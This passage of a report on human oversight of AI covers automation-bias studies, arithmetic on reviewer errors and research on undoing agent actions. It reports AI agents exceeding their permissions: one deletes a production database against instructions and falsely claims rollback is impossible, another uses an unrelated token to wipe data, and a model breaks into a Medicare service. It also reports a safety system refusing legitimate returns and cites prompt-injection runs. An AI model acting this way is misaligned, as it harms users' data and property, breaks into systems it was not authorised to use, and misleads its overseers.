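Workers investigated 66 per cent of the calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigations of the calls that should have scored higher were often justified. More than half led the agency to open a case, compared with 15 per cent of other investigations in the same range.

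This is good evidence that trained staff don't simply follow a score, even when disregarding it takes extra work, but weaker evidence about how many errors they corrected. Workers still investigated more than half of the families the tool had flagged by mistake, though some of those families may have needed investigating for other reasons. The recalculated score is what the tool should have displayed, and it can also be wrong about a child. The agency didn't investigate the families whose calls workers closed, so the figures don't show how many of those calls should have led to help.

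### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Controlled experiments can measure errors more directly because the researchers know the right answers. Many test for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount contrary information. This bias can make people accept a wrong suggestion or miss a problem that the system didn't flag. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject useful advice after seeing the system make a mistake.

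In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. All the doctors had trained in using AI. Half received the model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. The second group's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. The doctors could disregard the advice, but many evidently didn't notice when it was wrong.

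*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, the experts followed advice that moved their initial estimate across a 25 per cent threshold. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of those assessments and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, a net increase of nine errors.

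The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7 per cent, or 38 of 560 assessments. This understates the risk when the AI's advice is wrong, because the 560 include assessments where it was right and couldn't mislead anyone. Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer who can approve a decision with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree has a similar reason to let errors through.

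### Why some reviewers catch more errors

The hotline workers had information that didn't come from the tool. They heard the call and could open the county's records, which showed a family's correct history even when the tool had replaced it with zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information was a key reason for the workers' success. A reviewer who sees only the score and the same faulty inputs would have little chance of noticing the fault.

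The workers had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed. It isn't clear whether people hired later would do as well.

Explanations can substitute for independent information, but less reliably. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can make people rely on AI too much, but they help when checking an answer is easier than working it out. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. Some information about the system may help too. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts decided parole cases more fairly when the AI's recommendations came with a chart of its overall bias, which no individual parole file would have revealed.

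Reviewers need time to use the information they have. Commercial content moderators often review hundreds of posts a day, with only seconds for each, so they can hardly investigate the context of a disputed joke. At that speed, even a knowledgeable reviewer may do no better than a careless one.

Incentives may explain much of the disagreement between laboratory studies of automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who often earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. Studies of experts doing realistic work found weaker evidence or none. But expertise doesn't fully protect against it, since the trial in Pakistan and the tissue experiment involved medical experts and still found harm from wrong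 advice.

The type of task alone doesn't explain the conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate automation bias with diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion with forecasts of what people will do. But the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* found that most of the studies reporting automation bias used forecasting tasks.

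Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with a system. The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to give this authority to the people who supervise them. But discretion can introduce new unfairness. When judges in Kentucky received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, they overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another study of Kentucky, in which judges first adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether judges are using their authority well.

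### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer examines all 1,000 and corrects 40 per cent of the errors, or 20. She also wrongly reverses 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 29 errors. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 59, even though she is more than 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one.

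Her review makes things worse because there are so many more correct decisions for her to spoil. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of errors she catches and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly reverses. She reduces the number of errors only if:

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*).

More than half of her reversals must therefore be right, but here only 20 out of about 49 are. To pass half by changing only one rate, she would have to wrongly reverse fewer than 2.1 per cent of the correct decisions instead of 3 per cent, or catch more than 57 per cent of the errors instead of 40 per cent.

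The same reviewer is much more useful when the system is worse:

| Errors before review | Errors she fixes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |
| 50 | 20 | 29 | 59 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |

As a system improves, an agency needs better reviewers or a better way of choosing what they review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, also supports this conclusion. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI on their own. The experiments predate current AI systems, so people now outperform AI on fewer tasks.

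Appeals can help by sending the reviewer cases that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose people dispute 100 of the 1,000 decisions, including 30 of the 50 errors. If the reviewer performs as before but sees only those cases, she fixes 12 errors and adds about two, which reduces the total from 50 to 40. The other 20 errors never reach her because nobody disputed them. To find some of those, an agency could also send her decisions the model was uncertain about. Huang and Grote note that information about this uncertainty could also help someone argue for a reversal.

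*Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging the output of an AI that they know is usually right, and finds it hard to give them useful help. One possible reason is that most of the AI's outputs are correct, so help that makes reviewers more suspicious may let them catch more errors but can also make them reverse more correct decisions.

A count of errors measures harm only if every error does equal harm. Suppose the system's 50 errors wrongly stop people's benefits, while the reviewer's errors pay people who aren't entitled to them. Her review is worthwhile if a wrongful stop does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. A court that reasoned as the majority did in *Goldberg* would probably think it does, since later payment can't undo an eviction. At a child-welfare hotline, the reviewer's errors could be more serious, because a worker who wrongly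 disregards a high score may leave a child in danger.

Few policies require a check that reviewers meet any such standard. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for human oversight. He found that they rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and concluded from the research that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. The hotline study is an exception to his conclusion about people's reliability, although its workers had unusually good conditions for catching errors.

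Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification before the agency adopts the system. He doesn't want to remove the humans and leave the decisions to software.

An agency could gather such evidence by mixing cases with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate a catch rate of 40 per cent to within about 10 percentage points. It would need many more correct cases, because whether the reviewer in the example helps depends on whether they wrongly reverse 2 per cent or 3 per cent of them. With about 1,000 correct cases, the agency could estimate a 3 per cent rate to within one percentage point.

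## Software tests of undoing what an AI agent has done

A reviewer who catches a mistake can't repair it if the software gives her no way to undo it. Researchers have begun to test what software can undo. Typically they let a program change a prepared file or database, try to reverse the change, and compare the result with another state, usually the original. The choice of comparison affects which repairs count as successful.

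### Lost options and cancelled bookings

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, which penalises an AI system for putting states of the world out of reach. Suppose a robot works in a room with two vases. Each vase is intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. While both are intact, the robot could still bring about any of the four. After it breaks one vase, only two states remain reachable, and after it breaks both, only one does. The penalty is:

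*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*a*, *s*), 0)

Here *a* is the actual state, *b* is a baseline state, *N* is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*, *s*) is 1 if the robot can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. The penalty is therefore 2/4, or 0.5, for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. If the penalty depended only on whether the robot could return to the starting state, it would be the same for one broken vase as for two, and a robot that had broken one would have no incentive to avoid breaking the other.

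Krakovna and colleagues set the robot's penalty by comparing the actual state with the one that would have followed if the robot had done nothing at its latest step. Comparing with the starting state would also penalise the robot when a person in the room ate her lunch, which nobody can reverse, and so give it a reason to stop her. The measure requires a list of possible states and a way to work out which lead to which. That is feasible in the small simulated worlds where they tested it, but not for a company's records.

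Business software usually relies on an idea from Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga is a long job divided into steps, each paired with a compensating transaction, a further action that cancels the step's effect. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose an agent is booking a trip. It books a $400 flight and then a hotel, but no hire car is available, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller no longer has a half-booked trip, but the airline keeps $50 of her fare, and another guest may have paid more elsewhere because the hotel looked full. If the flight had been non-refundable, the agent should have booked it last.

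### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi drew on both ideas to define five reversibility classes, which let software check how recoverable a tool call is before an agent makes it. Several of their examples come from Git, a program that records successive versions of a project's files.

| Class | When it applies | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows in a database | Act alone |
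| **R1, restorable** | The call meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Saving a new version in Git (a "commit") | Act, then tell someone |
| **R2, compensable** | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the changes marked for the next Git commit | Ask every time |
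| **R4, irreversible** | The call discloses something or causes another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Rewriting rows in a database | Never act alone |

An agent can meet one requirement for exact restoration and still fail the others. Suppose it wrongly changes an employee's salary. A log of the old figure provides the saved state, but the agent lacks the authority to restore it if only the payroll manager can edit salaries. If the employee has already received a payslip, someone outside the system has also seen the change.

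A call with several effects gets the rating of its worst effect, and a call that the software doesn't recognise is rated R4. A company can lower a rating by saving a copy before the call, but the original rating returns if the copy fails. Saving a copy never lowers the rating of a disclosure.

The researchers rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They rated 62.1 per cent of the tools R0 and 21.5 per cent R4, with the rest in between. Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 were R4. These figures count tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions in practice.

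The ratings are drafts that the researchers made with AI assistance. The only human check was Sufi's review of 150 tools, in which he mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed and left two tools unrated. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 of the other 148 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

He mostly agreed with the registry about tools at the extremes, giving the same rating to 58 of the 68 it had rated R0 or R4, but he did so for only 17 of the 80 rated R1, R2 or R3. He agreed about only one of the 31 tools that the registry had rated restorable. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so agreement across the whole registry would probably be higher, at about 74 per cent if the same pattern held. But ratings would be most useful for the tools in between, where the two sets rarely agreed, because few companies need help to see that reading a file is harmless and publishing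 it isn't.

Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. For example, an edit to a shared document may be reversible if nobody opens the document first, but not if a customer has already read it. A label on the tool therefore can't show in advance whether an edit will be reversible.

### Restoring a file that a colleague has edited

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works. In one set of tests, a program saved a copy of a text file and then edited the original. In some cases, a simulated colleague later edited the file too. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the program's edit. They restored the whole saved copy, restored it only if nobody had edited the file after the program did, or used a three-way merge. The merge compares the saved copy, the program's version and the current version, and reverses only the program's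 changes.

Suppose a file gives the time of a meeting in one paragraph and the venue in another. An agent wrongly changes the time from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m., and a colleague then corrects the venue. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit brings back the right time but also the wrong venue. A three-way merge brings back the right time and keeps the corrected venue. If the colleague had also changed the time, to 4 p.m., the two changes to that line would conflict, and a person would have to choose between them.

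| After the program's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person | Program's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |

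Each combination gave the same result on all four versions of the file that the researchers tried. Restoring the whole copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where the file contained any. Leaving the file for a person to fix is safer, but the mistake remains until they do.

### Git, databases and closed tabs

Git's usual command for removing the latest commit can undo the wrong person's commit. In a test run twice, an agent made a commit, a colleague made another, and the researchers then ran the command. Both times it removed the colleague's commit from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

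Undoing a commit can also lose information that is easy to overlook. If the agent commits while Git is partway through merging two lines of work, the usual undo command restores the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. The registry had rated the commit tool R1, but the test shows that the rating needs a condition.

The clearest case of harm from restoring the starting state involved SQLite, a widely used database program. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the researchers deleted the table to undo the agent's action. This returned the database exactly to its original state, but it also deleted the colleague's row. The undo would have passed a test that checked only whether the original state had been restored.

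No repair could have satisfied everyone in that case. The colleague's row was in the table the agent had created, so deleting the table would also delete the row. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing doesn't help, because there would have been no table to add a row to. Someone has to decide whether to keep the table or move the row elsewhere before deleting the table.

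Recovery is sometimes possible even when a tool is rated R4. The registry gives that rating to the SQLite tool for rewriting rows, which makes each change permanent before anyone can cancel it. But when the researchers had saved the old value, they could write it back, even after a colleague had changed a different row. If the colleague had changed the same row, the repair did not overwrite her value. Whether they could undo a change therefore depended on what they had saved and what had happened since, as well as on the tool.

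Closing a browser tab showed how much recovery can depend on details that an agent may not know. The researchers typed a draft, closed the tab and tried to get the draft back:

- **An ordinary text box:** Reopening the closed tab recovered the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.
- **A formatted text editor with no saved copy:** The draft was lost in all three browsers.
- **A page that saved every change on the computer:** The draft came back in all three, even when the researchers simply visited the page again.
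- **A page that saved only the first change:** Visiting the page again brought back an out-of-date draft.

The tests used different methods to control the browsers, so Safari itself may not have caused the difference. The results still show that the same "close tab" action can be harmless on one page but destroy an hour's writing on another.

### Whether the ratings reduce requests for approval

If an agent can safely make restorable changes by itself, people should have fewer requests to review. Waghmare and Sufi tested this using records of 2,158 runs on simulated tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025. They counted how often their gate, the program that decides when an agent must ask, would have requested approval, and compared this with the count under a rule requiring approval before every change.

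The gate did not reduce the number of requests. In 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. It would have made four fewer in office tasks, 13 more in workplace chat tasks, and the same number in each of the other five areas. Of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without a request under the gate and 118 under the simple rule.

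The gate did better in the other 949 runs, which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have asked before all 29 actions and the simple rule before 18. But the gate's whole advantage came from treating web page visits as a way for data to leak out. When the researchers counted them as ordinary reading, the gate would also have asked before only 18 actions.

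Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed one request from the ordinary runs and 14 from the runs with hidden instructions. In those 14 cases, someone could have restored the file later, but nobody would have checked the change before it happened. Being able to undo an action doesn't make it authorised, and an attacker may benefit from it before anyone notices.

These figures were calculated from old records, and no agent ran again under the gate. A real refusal would have changed what the agent did next, so the figures can't show how many attacks or mistakes the gate would have prevented.

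### Looking for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of recovery steps before an agent changes anything. If the system can't find a good enough sequence, it refuses the change.

A person first writes rules saying which tool can reverse or compensate for which action. A compensating step gets a score of *w* × (1 − *l*), where *w* is the person's confidence in the rule and *l* is the share of value lost. An exact reversal has no loss, so its score is just *w*. Using up something irreplaceable or sending a message outside the system scores 0. The score for a whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

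φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

POLAR scores how well each change in an agent's plan can be reversed, and allows the plan if the lowest score is at least 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a customer's seat and hotel. It can reverse the seat change exactly, for a score of 1, and rebook the original hotel for a fee, for a score of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The lower score is 0.855, so POLAR would allow both changes. If the plan also included emailing the customer a voucher, the lowest score would be 0 and POLAR would refuse the plan.

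Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Each model attempted 50 tasks three times in each setting, with and without POLAR. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher with POLAR in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but the two strongest got worse. Five of the six got worse on shop tasks, and one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

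Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding ways to undo changes. The airline rules contain no exact reversals, partly because rebooking a cancelled trip creates a new reservation number. When the researchers allowed only exact reversals, POLAR therefore refused nearly every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. A weak agent that makes many wrong bookings may do better by making fewer bookings.

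POLAR also refused legitimate customer requests. In the shop, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because its rules treated them as having effects outside the system, though a customer returning shoes doesn't need the return to be reversible. Kang and colleagues didn't label the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so the 1,745 refusals don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented. They also didn't run the recovery sequences POLAR found, which may not all work.

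### When the user changes her mind halfway

*Revisable by Design* examines a different reason for undoing an agent's work, which is that the user gives it a new instruction partway through a task. It sorts actions into four classes that roughly correspond to R0, R1, R2 and R4, and defines a task's reversibility ratio as:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or that the agent can exactly reverse) / (all tools available for the task)

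If nine of an agent's 12 tools are in those two classes, its ratio is 0.75. The paper argues that tasks with a lower ratio are harder to adapt to new instructions. But the ratio doesn't measure how the agent uses its tools. An agent with nine tools for drafting and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.9, even if it spends most of the task emailing customers.

The paper's main argument holds without the ratio. Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, such as sending an email, neither better planning nor a more capable model can fully satisfy that instruction. The organisation would have to add a way to cancel or compensate for the action, or have the agent delay irreversible steps.

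When a new instruction arrives, the paper's method returns the agent to the point just before the first conflicting action that it can't exactly reverse. The agent keeps its work up to that point, reverses or compensates for later actions where it can, and makes a new plan. In one example, the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. It kept eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and continued.

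The main test consisted of 1,008 runs of DeepSeek-V3, a model from 2024, with simulated tools for planning an event, arranging travel or publishing a report. A separate AI model graded the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instruction | Average quality | Steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
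| Ignore the instruction | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict saved most of the work that a restart threw away, with little or no loss of quality. The evidence that it beats continuing is weaker. In a breakdown by reversibility ratio, going back scored higher than continuing at 0.75, the same at 1 and 0.25, and lower at 0.5. That breakdown is hard to reconcile with the table above, because continuing scored at least 2.78 at every ratio but averaged only 2.78 in the table. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, going back scored 2.07 and ignoring the instruction scored 2.08.

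### What an agent should remember afterwards

Returning an agent to an earlier point can also make it forget what it learned from its mistake. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that restores the earlier state but keeps a record of what went wrong. On simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the method completed 76.75 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.37 per cent for restoring the state without the record, 70.48 per cent for keeping the record without restoring the state, and 67.89 per cent for doing neither.

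A simulated laboratory can return completely to an earlier state, but restoring an agent usually doesn't reverse its effects on outside systems. If an agent pays an invoice and its operator then restores the agent to a point before the payment, the agent has no memory of paying and may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes research on this problem, in which a restored agent resends a request and repeats an irreversible effect. The proposed solution is to keep a record of outside effects that survives the restoration, so the agent can look up the earlier result instead of repeating the request.

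Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 described any way of rolling back, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after something had gone wrong, or what resources it required.

The figure of 27 is approximate. Two people who independently classified a sample agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. The figure also combines work on correcting an agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, which is the rarest of the three. The search covered only part of the research on agents and ended in June 2026, before Waghmare and Sufi published their recovery tests. Still, the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback and related controls, so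 the small number is unlikely to be due only to where they looked.

### What prepared tests leave out

We can usually learn more about production systems from a failure in a prepared test than from a success. If undoing a commit loses Git's record of a merge on an otherwise idle computer, the same command can lose it on a busy one. But a success may depend on conditions the researchers created.

Waghmare and Sufi's tests started with a known change to undo. In a working company, somebody first has to notice a problem and work out which of an agent's many actions caused it. The test program also had permission to write the old data back, whereas the firm with the deleted booking database had to wait for its host. In the tests, no customer had read the changed files, and no other software had copied the mistake into an invoice or a report.

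Edits in the tests also happened one at a time. A program that restores a file only if nobody has changed it must first check the file and then overwrite it. If someone saves a change between those two steps, the program may erase it. The tests didn't cover such collisions, crashes during a repair, expired backups, or permissions that change before anyone tries to use them.

The researchers chose tools and situations to test particular claims instead of sampling at random. They also didn't measure how long recovery would take in a working company. Restoring a short text file is almost instant, but loading a large database can take hours, and the time limit for undoing a payment or a deletion may pass before the loading finishes.

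## Activity records and incidents from AI agents in use

Prepared tests can show whether an undo procedure works on a known change, but not how often agents in use take irreversible actions. The companies that run AI models hold records that could show this. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published some figures in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### What a million tool calls contained

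Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify each call from the instructions and conversation around it. According to Claude:

- 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer;
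- 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way;
- 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

About 8,000 calls were irreversible and about 270,000 had no apparent human involvement, but the totals don't show how many were both. If human involvement was as common in irreversible calls as in all calls, about 2,200 irreversible calls had no apparent human involvement. The true number could be anywhere from zero to about 8,000. Knowing it would be more useful than the published percentages, because a person can prevent an irreversible action only by refusing it beforehand.

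The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it said a call had no human involved, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Even when a person is involved, they don't necessarily catch mistakes, as the experiments on human reviewers showed.

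Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5 per cent of the tools in their registry in the irreversible class, R4, which is about 27 times the share of calls that Anthropic reported as irreversible. Both figures can be right because one counts tools and the other counts calls. Suppose an agent has ten tools, two of them irreversible, and makes 250 calls. If two of those calls send emails and the rest read or edit files, a fifth of the agent's tools are irreversible but only 0.8 per cent of its calls are. Waghmare and Sufi also rated each tool by its worst effect, while Claude judged what a particular call appeared to do.

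Counting calls also gives more weight to agents that make a lot of them. If one coding agent makes 500 file edits, and ten office agents each make nine harmless calls and send one email, only ten of the 600 calls are irreversible (1.7 per cent), but ten of the 11 agents have done something irreversible. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's sample, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files.

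The sample covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and some of the calls came from tests. Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the financial trades were real. It later analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, but mainly to learn whether people without coding experience could direct complex technical work. The 0.8 per cent figure therefore applies to agents that are now about a year old.

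### From one call to a long run

A small share of irreversible calls can still affect many runs, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in each one. If every call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one in a run of *n* calls would be:

P = 1 − 0.992*ⁿ*

For 10 calls this is about 8 per cent, for 100 calls 55 per cent and for 500 calls 98 per cent.

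The calls in a run are not independent, though. An agent repairing code in a test environment may make 1,000 calls without an irreversible one, while an agent that has just emailed one customer may be about to email 50 more. Whatever the pattern, runs of 100 calls contain 0.8 irreversible calls on average if the overall rate is 0.8 per cent. The share of runs affected depends on how those calls cluster:

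| How irreversible calls fall across runs of 100 calls | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in a run | 80% |
| Independently | 55% |
| Only in one run out of ten, where 8% of calls are irreversible | 10% |
| Only in runs where every call is irreversible | 0.8% |

A company would have to follow agent runs from start to finish to find the real figure. Anthropic can do that for Claude Code but has no reliable way to link separate API calls from its customers' agents.

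Most irreversible calls presumably do what the user wanted. If one in 200 of them was a mistake, the sample contained about 40 irreversible mistakes. At the same rates, a service handling ten million calls a day would make 400 such mistakes daily.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks its users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 used it in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

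Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. Many interruptions, however, seem to have little to do with preventing harm. In 32 per cent of cases users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

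The two forms of control aren't interchangeable either, since interrupting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Monitoring works well for file edits that are easy to reverse, which make up most of Claude Code's work. It works poorly for payments and deletions, because a single call can do all the damage before anyone reads it.

On complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. About 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These figures do not show whether it stopped before the actions that most needed a human decision.

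Human involvement was also less common on more complex tasks. On the public API, Claude identified it in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent of those on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the longest runs may well get the least checking per action, even though they have the most chances to include an irreversible one.

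### A rollback that worked after the agent ruled it out

Records of individual incidents show what happens when such a call goes wrong. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an events business and online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his account that the agent deleted the production database, the one the finished app uses, although he had told it not to change any code without permission. The database held business contacts.

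Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. In posts of 18 July reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had assured him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then reported that this was wrong and "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) attributes the false answer to the agent and says Lemkin recovered the data manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, that instead credits the company with the recovery.

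The Stack found that Replit's public documentation already described a rollback as discarding all later changes, including those to the database. Yet the agent's mistake spread to news coverage. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, although it also quoted Masad saying the company had backups.

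All four conditions of a working challenge were met here. Lemkin knew of the deletion, it was his app, Masad replied within days, and the data still existed. But Lemkin nearly didn't learn that the data could be restored, because the agent had told him it couldn't be. If he had believed the agent and spent a week re-entering contacts, restoring the old copy would have erased that work. If he had waited until the backup expired, the data would have been lost for good. A company should therefore let users check what they can recover without asking the agent that caused the loss.

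Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would have prevented this deletion. Replit now requires users to type "restore" before it replaces a live database with a backup. It keeps the replaced data, but users need help from support staff to recover it.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

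On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS. The earlier example of the vanished car-rental bookings comes from this incident. The firm's founder, Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, quotes Crane as saying that the agent's credentials didn't match while it was working in a test environment, and that it then found a token, or access key, unrelated to its task. The firm had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway, its cloud host, accepted it for any operation, including deleting storage volumes. If the token had worked only for domains, the deletion would have failed.

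The deletion took nine seconds and required only one call. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, Railway's software didn't require confirmation or check whether the volume belonged to the test environment. It also stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so the same call destroyed both. The newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. A rental business that took 40 bookings a day would have lost the records of about 3,600, including most of those for the coming weekend.

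Particle News reports that Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, then introduced delayed deletion. So the deletion was irreversible for the agent, nearly irreversible for PocketOS, and reversible for Railway. Someone classifying the call from its text alone could not have known this, which is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's 0.8 per cent figure.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, which he called a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can produce a convincing account without any reliable record of what led to its actions, and Replit's agent had been wrong about something much easier to check. The token's permissions and the location of the backups better explain how the deletion was possible.

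PocketOS knew what had happened and was a paying customer of the company that could repair the damage. Its difficulty was with the fourth condition, an adequate remedy, which for a time did not seem to exist. Travellers whose reservations were lost were worse off because they had no dealings with either company.

Crane and Lemkin also complained publicly on X. That may have helped them reach people who could restore their data, and a customer without an audience might have waited longer.

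### Twelve weeks before Medicare's agency knew

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI model breached an Australian Medicare website while working on an ordinary research question. OpenAI was training and testing the model without all the safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the company's explanation. The model had trouble finding the figures, discovered a way into the non-public part of Medicare's statistics service, and ran commands there. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

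The service belongs to Services Australia, the agency that had collected the Robodebts. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages released to Parliament to reconstruct what followed. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported the public disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the service | 0 |
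| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government discloses the breach | 97 |

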